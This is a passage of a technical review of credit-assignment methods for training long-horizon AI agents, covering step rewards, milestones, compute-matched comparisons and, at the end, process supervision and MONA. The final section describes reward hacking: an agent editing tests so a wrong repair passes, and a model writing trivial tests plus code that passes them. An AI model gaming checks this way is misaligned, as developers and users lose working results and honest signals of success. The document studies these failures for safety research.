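An agent can make the answer more predictable without acting well. *CIGPO* (2026), which also rewards information gain, compared the total gain in 3,972 attempts. Correct attempts averaged 4.06 and wrong ones 2.10, but attempts that broke the required answer format averaged 2.97, even though their answers earned no credit. The paper also notes that a higher gain may just mean the question was easier.

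The export task shows how the measure could credit the decisive mistake. Suppose the correct repair serves as the known answer. At call 7 the agent opens a file that contains both the live and the retired date formats. A frozen model may assign the correct repair a higher probability after reading this file, so call 7 would receive positive credit even though the agent takes the wrong format from it. The penalty would come later, once the agent commits to the retired format in its own text. Deleting the old files at call 41 might not change the prediction at all.

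The opposite error, penalizing a sensible check, is also possible. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the question is how many of three women share a surname. The agent already had enough evidence when it searched an incomplete page for the name "Bush" and found nothing, and the correct answer then became much less predictable. Tao and colleagues attribute the penalty to the agent's false conclusion that none of the women had that name. But the penalty falls on the search, which was reasonable, and the mistake was the conclusion the agent drew from it.

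Prior knowledge can distort the measure too. Zhao and colleagues found 3,321 training questions for which the usual document collection lacked the necessary evidence. Their outcome-trained agent still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, probably often from memory. If the frozen model has also memorized an answer, the gap is small from the start, and a search that finds real evidence can barely narrow it.

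Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits short answers. A coding task may need a patch across several files, and many patches may pass the same tests. An export agent that converted the dates in another module could solve the problem while making the reference patch less likely, and would lose credit for a valid solution. HCAPO and Self-Credit avoid this because they need only the outcome, not the text of a correct answer. *InfoPO*, a method for agents that have to clarify vague requests, instead credits a turn when the feedback changes what the agent is likely to do next. This does not require a known answer, but the change in behaviour may be for the worse.

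Most of the evidence comes from search, where the agent's calls leave the documents unchanged and what it finds stays true. HCAPO's household and shopping tasks are exceptions, but its WebShop attempts took only six to eight steps. The search attempts vary widely in length. One set of 830 TRACE evaluation attempts averaged 4.5 calls, while Self-Credit's agents averaged about 38 turns on BrowseComp-Plus. ABSeeker provides the best evidence beyond 100 turns, from one small model. Software work differs from search because a transcript can contain everything needed to predict the right repair while the files are still broken.

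## The case for checkable milestones and shorter segments

Supporters of checkable milestones and shorter segments want to shorten the horizon. They would use programs or written checklists to check what they can along the way, and train on pieces of the trajectory that are short enough to supervise. For example, a program can test the export files long before the agent has finished with them. At call 20, it could run the half-repaired script on a single order and inspect the output.

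In the earlier example of a chain where every step must be correct, most ten-step attempts succeed but hardly any 100-step attempts do. Training on short, checked segments that start from a correct state would therefore produce plenty of successes and failures to compare, while training on the whole task would produce almost only failures.

Cutting a task short loses no information if the score at the cut equals the value at that point. Suppose a developer cuts the export attempt after call 20. By the earlier figures, the chance of success there is 70% if the agent read the live settings at call 7 and 10% if it misread them. Scores of 0.7 and 0.1 would give call 7 the same advantage as training on the full task, +0.3 or −0.3. But if the check only tests whether the script runs without an error, both attempts score 1 and the misreading is not penalized. A milestone score substitutes for the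 value, so it helps only if it separates attempts that are likely to succeed from those that are not.

### What MiniMax rewards along the way

The simplest checks concern form. In its February 2026 account of Forge, the system that trained M2.5, MiniMax describes a process reward that penalises mixing languages and certain errors in calling tools. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a later technical report, lists language mixing and badly formatted tool calls, and adds a reward for well-structured intermediate reasoning. Two other terms enter the reward for each step:

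r_t = α · process + β · speed + performance

Performance is success at the task. Speed compares the attempt's completion time with a reference time, which encourages the agent to run tools in parallel. The coefficients α and β set the weight of the first two terms. The advantage of a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, minus a baseline B for the trajectory:

Â_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T − B

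The formula in the February post includes only speed and performance, while the later one includes all three terms.

Suppose call 30 of the export attempt is badly formatted and receives a penalty of 0.1. The sums for calls 1 to 30 then fall by 0.1, and those for calls 31 to 53 stay the same, so later calls are not penalized for an error they could not have caused. But every sum includes the final result in full, so all 53 calls still get the same credit for success or failure, as they do under GRPO.

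Checks of this kind rarely raise false alarms, take almost no compute, and stay valid as the policy changes. But they would miss the decisive error, because call 7 is a correctly formatted request to open a real file. The speed term might even discourage the agent from reopening that file later, since rechecking takes time.

The published results do not isolate the effect of the process reward. Between M2.5 and M2.7, scores rose from 51.7 to 57.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 26.6 to 39.8 on NL2Repo, an internal test of building whole software projects. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* links the largest gains to new training data.

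### Process scores for failures only

A checklist can cover the substance of a task as well as its form. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), published in June by a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes Agents-A1, an agent with 35 billion parameters. To train its tool-calling skills, a language model checks each attempt against a rubric, and the process score is the share of rubric items the attempt satisfies. Only failed attempts receive this score:

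A = A_outcome + 0.5 · A_process if the attempt failed, and A = A_outcome if it succeeded

The team standardises A_process among failed attempts only. They reason that a successful attempt already satisfies every item, so a process score would count the same achievement twice. Among failures, the score ranks attempts by how close they came to success.

Suppose one of four export rollouts passes, and the other three satisfy different numbers of items on a four-item rubric.

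| Result | Items satisfied | Outcome part | Process part | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 4 | +1.73 | none | +1.73 |
| Fail | 3 | −0.58 | +0.61 | +0.03 |
| Fail | 2 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fail | 1 | −0.58 | −0.61 | −1.19 |

The best failed attempt has an advantage slightly above zero, so training makes its actions a little more likely. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if the misreading at call 7 caused the failure, training reinforces that call too. When success is rarer, the outcome penalty is smaller, and training is more likely to reinforce a failed attempt in this way.

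The team applied this method to only 64 hard tasks, chosen because the model often came close to solving them, and reused each task many times. Together with supervised training on tool use, the method raised the score on VitaBench, a set of simulated service tasks, from 26.0 to 44.2. On τ²-Bench, the score rose from 32.5 to 82.5, but the team measured the starting score itself, and the starting model's developer reports 81.2. Most of that gain may therefore come from differences in test setup. Neither comparison separates the effect of the process score from that of the supervised training.

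Agents-A1's search training uses simpler rules as well. An attempt can include up to 300 tool calls, and it loses reward for continuing beyond a set number of rounds and for repeating a recent search or reopening a recent page. These rules suit a search agent that keeps repeating itself. But in the export task, a similar rule could penalise reopening the configuration file, the action most likely to save the attempt.

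### A verifier that checks one claim at a time

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) separates checking from training. The software extracts claims and other items that a fixed rule can test, such as a quotation, an equation or a program version with its test record. The rule uses only that item and the records needed to check it. It does not use the agent's full reasoning or estimate whether the attempt will succeed, so its scores do not depend on the current policy.

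Each score goes to the step that produced the item. If p_t is the total for step *t*, and E is the correctness of the final answer, the step rewards are

r_t = (1 − w) · p_t before the last step, and r_T = w · E + (1 − w) · p_T at the last

Training starts with w = 1, which rewards only the final answer. After 50 updates, each group of rollouts gets a random weight between 0 and 1.

The table gives the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA.

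| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 46.8% |
| Evidence checks only, using human annotations | 47.3% |
| Final answer only | 57.7% |
| Final answer and a language-model judge | 58.3% |
| Final answer and the verifier | 60.2% |
| Final answer and evidence checks, using human annotations | 61.4% |

Rewarding nearly ideal evidence checks achieved little by itself, but rewarding them along with the final answer added 3.7 points over rewarding the final answer alone. The verifier achieved about two-thirds of that gain without the annotations. It also added 2.5 points when Xu and colleagues trained with PPO instead of GRPO. On visual maths problems, the language-model judge did slightly better than the verifier (35.2% compared with 34.5%), perhaps because fixed rules could not detect whether the model had interpreted the picture correctly.

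All these tasks were short, and Xu and colleagues note that passing a check proves only that the tested property holds. In the export task, a rule might check whether the date format in the script appears in the configuration file. The retired format does appear there, so the misreading would pass. A rule that required the format to come from the live settings would catch the mistake, but someone would have to anticipate it.

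Unlike the Agents-A1 method, the verifier also distinguishes between rollouts when every rollout in a group succeeds. The final-answer scores then cancel out, and only the check scores remain. The check scores drive the update at almost full strength even if their weight is small, as SWE-TRACE's rubric scores do in groups where every rollout fails. A correct rollout with less checkable work can therefore receive a negative advantage.

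### KLong: overlapping pieces of very long attempts

Some tasks are too long to train on in one piece. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent mainly to reproduce machine-learning papers, which involves reading a paper, writing the code and running the experiments. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and does not fit in the model's context.

They first had the agent imitate thousands of attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, split into overlapping segments. Each segment begins with the same *pinned* material (the task description and the part of the attempt where the agent read the paper), followed by a stretch of later work. With segments of 200 turns and an overlap of 50, a 700-turn attempt would become five segments, starting at turns 1, 151, 301, 451 and 601. The pinned material keeps the goal in the model's context, and the overlap adds some recent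 history.

For reinforcement learning, a judge model scores the code against a *rubric tree*, a checklist that breaks large requirements into smaller ones. An agent writes this tree from the paper and its official code, which the agent in training is not allowed to consult. Liu and colleagues limit attempts to two hours at first, then four, then six. When time runs out, the judge scores whatever code exists, so even an unfinished attempt earns a graded reward.

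The scores below are from PaperBench, a test of reproducing 20 papers.

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General supervised training | 38.6 |
| Imitation of split attempts | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation brought the largest gain and lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733. Reinforcement learning added 6.7 points, but each longer limit also came with further training, so the table does not show how much the limits contributed. The final score was below the 69.8 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model KLong had imitated.

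The gains from reinforcement learning were smaller on other tasks. KLong solved 314 of 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, up from 304, and eight of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from seven. On a software security benchmark, it solved 23 of 300 tasks, up from 15.

A time limit changes what the agent learns to do first. With a two-hour limit, it may score better by writing many small pieces of code than by starting a long experiment that the paper needs. Gradually raising the limit reduces this bias, but even six hours is shorter than the average attempt after imitation training, which took 8.9 hours. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes a similar progression that raises the maximum context length separately for each kind of task.

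Splitting an attempt into segments also does not assign credit within it. The segments of one attempt appear to share the judge's score of its code, so a sound segment in a failed attempt receives the same penalty as the one that contained the mistake. Each segment's advantage is this score minus the average over all segments from all attempts, so longer attempts have more influence on the baseline. If one attempt scores 0.8 and has two segments, and another scores 0.3 and has eight, the average is 0.4, rather than the 0.55 it would be if both attempts counted equally.

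### How much of a trajectory to imitate

Even if splitting makes long attempts usable, a developer still has to decide how much of each one to use. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of about 59,000 recorded command-line attempts. They then tested each version with eight attempts per task.

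| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 8 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 9 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 9 | 51 hours |

Models trained on short pieces tended to stop too soon. Those trained on longer pieces learned more about recovering from errors, but the number of successes levelled off beyond 12,000 tokens. The average length of successful attempts also rose from 10.8 turns to 12.7, which Dang and colleagues interpret as a tendency to keep working unnecessarily.

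They explain the levelling-off with a bound on how much worse the trained model imitates whole trajectories than the best available model would:

excess error ≤ B(H) + c · √[(C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N]

H is the number of steps kept and N is the number of trajectories. B(H) is the penalty for never seeing the later steps, which falls as H grows. C(H) measures the complexity of what the model must learn, which rises with H because late situations vary more than early ones. The constant *c* does not depend on H, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The bound applies to imitation, not task success, and does not explain the unnecessary work.

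Dang and colleagues then trained on 8,000 tokens first and extended training to 16,000 tokens on selected trajectories, preferring those whose later parts had high probability under the first model. Using the top 75% raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using the top half raised it to 122 and cut total training time by 23%. But using the bottom half raised it to 120, so much of the benefit of training on half the trajectories came from the two stages rather than the selection. Selecting familiar continuations could also exclude unusual recoveries, such as an agent returning to a configuration file it had already read.

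The experiment did not use step rewards, and its attempts were much shorter than KLong's. It shows that training on later steps can help, but more in some trajectories than in others, which is a reason to supervise selected segments instead of the whole trajectory.

### Summaries as actions

An agent that shortens its own history decides where one segment of context ends and what the next one contains. MiniMax's training makes context pruning one of the agent's actions, and the shortened history becomes the state from which the agent acts next. With earlier models, MiniMax applied context management only after training, and performance fell because the models were unfamiliar with the altered histories. MiniMax reports a noticeable improvement from including context management in training but gives no figure.

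A summary needs its own credit in training because it affects every later decision. Suppose the export agent has a 10% chance of success before it summarises at call 30. The misleading note from the earlier example, "date format confirmed from configuration file", might reduce that chance to 2%, while a note that the format came from the retired settings might raise it to 50%. The two summaries would then have advantages of −0.08 and +0.40, even though both are well written and neither changes any files.

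MiniMax assigns credit over the whole attempt, so the summary gets credit based on the final result, like any other call. A direct test of the summary would be to write several versions at the same point and run continuations from each. Swapping summaries is easy, but the continuations take as much compute as any others.

Removing old material by a fixed rule avoids the problem of assigning credit for the agent's choice of what to remove. KLong's segments drop older turns and keep the pinned beginning. In M2.7's BrowseComp test, the software deletes all replies and tool results once they fill 30% of the maximum context. But fixed rules cannot be trained to keep the details that matter, so they may delete the one that would have revealed an error.

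### Who writes the milestones

Apart from the rules for form that MiniMax's developers wrote, these methods depend on a person or model knowing what good work on the task looks like. An agent that writes a rubric from a paper's official code may turn one team's design choices into requirements. KLong provides some evidence that this problem isn't severe. Its trained agent improved on PaperBench, even though the benchmark's official rubrics come from the papers' own authors and its official judge is a different model from the one used in training.

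The training judge, however, gave three other models 14.6, 33.6 and 60.7, above their official scores of 13.2, 29.9 and 52.3. The order was the same, but the gap widened as scores rose. Three models are also too few to show that the judge would rank similar attempts correctly, which training requires.

A rubric for the export task might require the agent to correct the date format in the export script. An agent that succeeded by converting the dates in another module, as in the earlier example, would fail this item. Agents-A1's rule would not penalise that success, because it gives process scores only to failures. But it would rank an almost successful attempt to convert the dates in another module below a worse attempt that edited the script. The rubric judges for software agents described earlier have the same problem. Milestones inferred from successful rollouts can include an alternative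 only after the agent has found it.

Milestones can also be added to the agent's observations instead of its reward. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) added hints and later progress information to the observations during training, then removed them for testing. The average score across two models and three training algorithms rose by 2.8 points. But one model's score on requests with missing information fell from 41% to 34%, perhaps because it had learned to follow prompts instead of asking for what it lacked. The science tasks allowed only 15 steps.

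### When the misread file crosses a boundary

Suppose a developer pins calls 1 to 6 of the export attempt and divides the rest into overlapping segments: calls 7 to 25, 21 to 39 and 35 to 53. Only the first segment contains the misreading. By the time the other two begin, the wrong date format is already in the script, and the agent may competently edit other modules to match it. All three segments pass if the developer scores them by whether the modules agree with each other. Giving every segment the final result instead makes all three fail, so training penalises competent work along with the mistake.

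Pinning call 7 as well would keep the configuration file visible throughout, so the agent or a judge could still compare the two formats. But the developer would need to know that this file mattered, and pinning every file would soon fill the context.

A better boundary check would run the script on one order at call 20 and pass the output to the accountants' program. The wrong format would fail 33 calls before the final tests, leaving only calls 7 to 20 to examine. The agent could also resume from a corrected copy, so later segments would not repeat the mistake. This works because the program can test a partial repair. If the script could not produce any output until call 50, the check would have to wait until then.

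Boundary checks can also catch damage that the final tests miss. Checking after call 41 whether the old export files still exist would detect their deletion, even if the repaired export never needed them. But no copy of the files remains, so the check would have to run before the deletion to prevent the loss.

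## Whether finer credit trains better agents at equal cost

Most of the methods described so far beat GRPO in their developers' own experiments. The gains may come from better credit, but methods that run continuations or use a judge also require more computation than the GRPO baseline, and their developers may have tuned them more carefully. With the same computation and tuning, GRPO might have performed as well.

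### What published comparisons hold equal

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that gives the whole attempt one score | 40 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| An ablation that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| The added cost of the credit method, as a number | 21 |
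| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Fewer than half of the papers fully match the budgets, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. The papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. The 39 ablations do not make up for these gaps. Switching off a credit method that needs continuations also removes the computation used to generate them, so the weaker result may come from worse credit or from less computation.

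Ablations that rest on single runs are also hard to interpret. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) compares its full method with four variants on WebShop and ALFWorld, using one training run per variant in each environment. Seven of the eight differences are between 0.6 and 3.1 percentage points, and the other is 8.3. If repeated runs of the same method varied by two or three points, most of these differences could be due to chance.

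### Counting the continuations

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, ran the most careful comparison at equal compute so far, though on maths problems without tools. They trained six models of up to 4 billion parameters in 1,668 runs, and specified their main comparisons in writing before each study. They gave each method the same number of generated tokens, counting discarded ones, and also compared methods at equal training time.

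Their main step reward cuts a solution into six segments at five points and runs four continuations from each cut. A segment's credit is the change in the success rate from its start to its end. On average, a continuation covers half the solution, so the 20 continuations use about as many tokens as ten full solutions, or about 91% of the total when the original solution is included. With the same number of tokens, training completed 584 updates with GRPO and 50 with the step reward.

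After an equal number of updates, the step reward led GRPO by 1.5 points. The table shows results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model at equal cost. It includes a learned critic, which predicts the value at each cut instead of measuring it.

| Source of step credit | Accuracy compared with GRPO, equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
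| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit from changes in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, value used as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because generating continuations in large batches takes less time per token than training on them. The critic generates no tokens, but fitting it increased training time by almost a quarter, which turned its small lead into a deficit.

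These comparisons stop early, when the most compute-intensive method has made only about 50 updates. In a further study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained four variants for as long as GRPO took to use its whole token budget. None of them beat GRPO. The version with four continuations per cut finished 3.3 points behind, and the version with one finished 1.1 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. A variant modelled on VinePPO also finished 1.1 points behind.

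VinePPO beat GRPO in its developers' experiments, described earlier. Singh and colleagues adapted VinePPO's way of assigning credit but not its full training recipe, so their result does not refute the original one. It does show that a method can lead at equal updates and be far behind at equal cost.

Continuations may compare even worse for agents, because each one also makes new tool calls. But the result mostly doesn't apply to methods that only rescore existing rollouts. GiGPO, for example, added almost nothing to training time, so extra computation can't explain its gains. For these methods, the quality of the baseline matters more.

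### How much a better baseline can gain

Singh and colleagues also tested an alternative to step credit that takes little compute: choosing problems that the model is predicted to solve about half the time. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 0.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But for the smaller model, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO worked just as well. Most of the gain also came from learning faster early on, since the lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when both methods trained for twice as long.

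Gains can also arise by chance. On another model, an apparent gain across six pairs of runs did not recur in eighteen new pairs. Most papers in Zhang's audit did not repeat the training, so some of their small gains would probably disappear in new runs too.

Many of the gains reported for agents, such as GiGPO's on ALFWorld, are much larger than two points, so a doubled learning rate is unlikely to explain them. The large gains on ALFWorld are good evidence that finer credit can help. A lead of a few points over a score copied from an earlier paper is weak evidence, because scores for the same method can differ widely between studies of agents, as GiGPO's did on WebShop.

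### Testing the signal without training an agent

Researchers can also test step scores directly instead of comparing trained agents. In *QVal*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026) argue that training experiments are expensive and that their results depend on unrelated engineering choices as well as the quality of the scores. Their test ranks possible actions by their Q-values under a strong reference policy, meaning the final reward expected if that policy continues after each action. A method does well if its scores rank the actions in the same order.

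Suppose a strong policy would complete the export repair in 95% of attempts after reading the live settings, 85% after listing the folder again, and 70% after reading the retired settings. A method that scores these actions 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 does well because it ranks them correctly, even though the scores themselves are wrong.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods from seven families in four environments, using six open-weight models. The methods include scores based on a model's confidence, on the similarity of text embeddings, and on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Simple prompting consistently beat the recent published methods, and methods from the same family performed alike. This pattern held across model sizes, environments and types of observation. *SignalBench*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, reports the same main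 findings.

If a plain prompt ranks actions better than a specialised method does, the gains from training with that method may come from extra computation or a weak baseline rather than better credit assignment. But the ranking test could also be measuring the wrong property, because ranking actions well under a strong policy does not guarantee better training.

One reason is that the agent in training may be much weaker than the reference policy. Suppose the export agent can either patch one line or rewrite the whole script. The strong policy succeeds in 95% of attempts after starting a rewrite and in 85% after a patch. The weaker agent succeeds in only 20% after starting a rewrite, because it usually fails to finish, and in 60% after a patch. A scorer that matches the strong policy's success rates would train the agent to choose the rewrite, lowering its success rate until it learns to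 finish one. If the agent is learning fast, the strong policy's ranking may be the better long-term guide, but a ranking based on a single policy can't show when this is the case.

The order also doesn't account for how strongly the scores influence training. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the step reward had five times the weight of the final reward's advantage. Its contribution to the update stayed almost perfectly aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. Accuracy still fell from 25% to 12%, probably because training pushed the model too far towards the step reward.

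The training algorithm also matters. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes GRPO training on ALFWorld with a step reward for predicting the next observation. By the end of every run, the agent predicted observations almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

The best evidence on whether such tests predict training results comes from a related test by Singh and colleagues, which measures how efficiently a reward's update improves accuracy. Per generated token, it ranked the three versions with continuations in the same order as training did. But the three were about equally efficient per update, so the ranking mostly reflected how many tokens each one needed. The test's predictions of final accuracy were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards in the table above. A test like this can identify signals that are unlikely to justify the tokens they require, but it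 cannot confirm a gain of a point or two.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) avoids the strong reference policy by comparing rewards with the final results of partly trained web agents. Among other things, it measures how often an attempt fails despite a progress score above 0.8. Rewards based on the website's underlying data matched success better than rewards for visible page changes or a language model's scores. This comparison tests whether a high total goes with success, but not whether the right step received the credit. In the export task, a scorer could penalise call 20 instead of call 7 and still give the failed attempt a low total.

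### The TravelPlanner experiment

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward and kept the training data, starting models and settings the same. The agents plan trips with six search tools, such as one for flights. A program then checks whether the finished plan follows common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel, and meets the user's requirements, such as a budget. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

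The success-only reward is 1 or 0. The dense reward adds up five scores: the share of common-sense checks passed, the share of requirements met, a point for passing all the checks, a point for meeting all the requirements, and a point for overall success. An intermediate reward leaves out the two shares, and a staged reward starts as the dense reward and switches to the success-only reward during training. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test tasks, plus the largest model's average accuracy on seven sets of unfamiliar questions.

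| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Intermediate | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staged rewards and larger ones from dense rewards, and that rewarding success alone is not enough. The success-only reward was never the best, but it was within 1.1 points of the best for the smallest model and 1.9 points for the largest. With 1,000 test tasks, the difference between two independent scores near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 3.3-point gap for the middle model is better evidence, though still not strong.

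The unfamiliar questions cover general knowledge, and the agent can only search Wikipedia. Training with the dense reward reduced accuracy from 41.9% to 36.7%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the travel task. Success-only training also reduced accuracy, to 38.7%, so most of the loss can't be due to density alone. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.6% with either reward, slightly above its 30.7% before reinforcement learning.

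The experiment does not directly compare process and outcome supervision, because even the dense reward scores parts of the final plan rather than the calls that led to it. It is therefore a graded outcome reward, like T1's. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding rewards for individual steps. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a similar case with computer-use agents. Its judge classifies each step, but in the main version training uses only the average of the step scores, so a good step gets no more credit than a bad one in the same attempt.

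The tasks were also short enough that final results remained fairly informative. The successful attempts used for supervised training averaged only 9.2 tool calls.

Other choices mattered more than the reward. The 3-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 25.9% when trained only on hard tasks and 49.9% when trained on a mixture of difficulties. Wu and colleagues also compared GRPO with ARPO, an algorithm that starts extra branches where the model seems uncertain. For the smallest model, ARPO raised the success rate from 30.1% to 37.5% but took 195 GPU-hours instead of 164. For the largest, it lowered the success rate from 62.8% to 58.3% and took 547 GPU-hours instead of 368. GRPO was therefore clearly better for the largest model, but the smallest model's results don't show which algorithm is better at equal compute, because GRPO didn't run for the extra 31 GPU-hours.

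### Long tasks with few decisions

Zhang calls the choice between more rollouts and more precise credit an open question, and conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as trajectories lengthen. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) argue that length is only part of the explanation. They call a turn *routine* if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final results, and *critical* otherwise. The *decision density*, ρ, is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

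Under GRPO, routine turns add only noise to each update. An exact advantage for each turn would be zero at every routine turn, so it would add none. Pernot and Retault compare the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the two updates as routine turns are added to a fixed number of critical ones:

SNR with exact turn credit / SNR with one score per attempt ∝ 1/√ρ

The number of attempts needed to average out noise is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the possible saving grows as 1/ρ. In the export task, 1/ρ is about 26 if two of the 53 calls are critical and 2 if half of them are. If we ignore the formula's unknown constant, a method that costs eleven times as much per attempt could be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

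This is an upper limit because it assumes exact values. With a learned critic, the advantage stops growing once the variance of the critic's errors exceeds the decision density. Adding routine calls therefore increases the possible benefit of step credit, but achieving that benefit requires a more accurate critic. Cutting the export attempt in five places would leave about nine calls in each segment, too many to isolate a single decision.

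Pernot and Retault tested the formula in an artificial environment where they could set the decision density exactly. The formula explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range. The gap in the number of training steps needed also widened as decisions became rarer. The test did not compare total computation, and real calls are rarely completely routine. But the theory could explain why finer credit helps on some long tasks and not on others of the same length.

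### A comparison that could settle the question

A fair test would vary both the number of calls and the share of them that are critical decisions. Researchers could build versions of the export task with 10, 50 and 250 calls. In one series, every version would contain two critical decisions, and the additional calls would be routine. In the other, one call in five would be critical.

| Calls in the task | Critical calls, first series | Critical calls, second series |
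|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 10 |
| 250 | 2 | 50 |

If the advantage of finer credit depends on decision density, it should grow with length in the first series and stay about the same in the second. If it depends on length itself, it should grow in both.

Every method would start from the same model and train on the same set of tasks, with the same limits on tool calls and GPU time. These limits would cover continuations, judge calls, cancelled rollouts and the training of any critic or judge. GRPO could use its allowance for more rollouts or more tasks. Each method would get the same number of trial runs to choose its learning rate and other settings. For each method that scores steps, another run would shuffle the scores among the steps of each attempt. If that run did as well as the original, the gain would not come from crediting the right steps.

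Researchers should compare the methods at several points during training, since an early lead can fade, and repeat each comparison with new random seeds. If the difference between paired runs has a standard deviation of three points, they need about 20 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

With large agents, this would take a lot of compute. *Tev* (2026) reports that training a 27-billion-parameter agent, with at most 64 tool calls per attempt, took about four days on four nodes of B200 GPUs. At eight GPUs per node, that is roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, about twice as many as Singh and colleagues used for all 1,668 of their runs on small models. Twenty pairs of such runs would take more than 120,000 GPU-hours to cover one method on tasks of one length.

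## Whether step rewards prevent exploitation or invite it

Step rewards affect how an agent earns its score as well as how fast the score rises. Suppose the export agent edits the project's tests at call 12 so that they accept the retired date format. The tests at call 53 then pass, and outcome supervision rewards the edit along with the other steps. Some researchers value process supervision for safety, because a supervisor who reads call 12 can refuse to reward the edit. Others reply that an agent can also learn to raise the supervisor's score without doing the task.

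### The safety argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for process supervision on safety grounds in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), part of an essay also known as "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Ought is a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning. They contrast trusting a system because its past results were good with trusting it because we understand why each part should do its job. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its plan and modules were well understood.

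Some proponents of process supervision argue that an agent gains nothing by gaming the measurement of results if training ignores those results. They expect a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions whenever that is the easier way to get a high evaluation. Process supervision requires people or machines to break a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own. Its proponents also expect constant pressure to abandon it, because training the whole system on a single metric almost always improves that metric.

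Lightman and colleagues likewise call process supervision "inherently safer", because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. They reported a negative tax for process supervision, meaning that it improved performance, but noted that this might not hold outside mathematics. However, that result came from choosing among finished solutions, so no model could learn to exploit the step scores.

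### MONA: approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that step rewards alone do not provide this safety. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so the agent learns a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward, by whatever route. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, stops later rewards from flowing back. At step *i*, ordinary training chooses the action that maximises

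r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ · r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² · r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

while MONA maximises only

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the supervisor's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent therefore learns to plan ahead from the supervisor's forecasts instead of from later outcomes.

In the export task, the edit to the tests brings no reward at call 12 but leads to one at call 53. Ordinary training credits call 12 with that later reward. Under MONA, call 12 gets only the supervisor's approval, and a supervisor who sees no good reason to change the tests will give none, even without recognising the edit as cheating. The method targets *multi-step* reward hacks like this one, which need at least two steps that achieve nothing separately. It does not prevent a single action that fools the supervisor.

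Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, giving both training methods the same rewards.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A judge scores the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set that all expect the same output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

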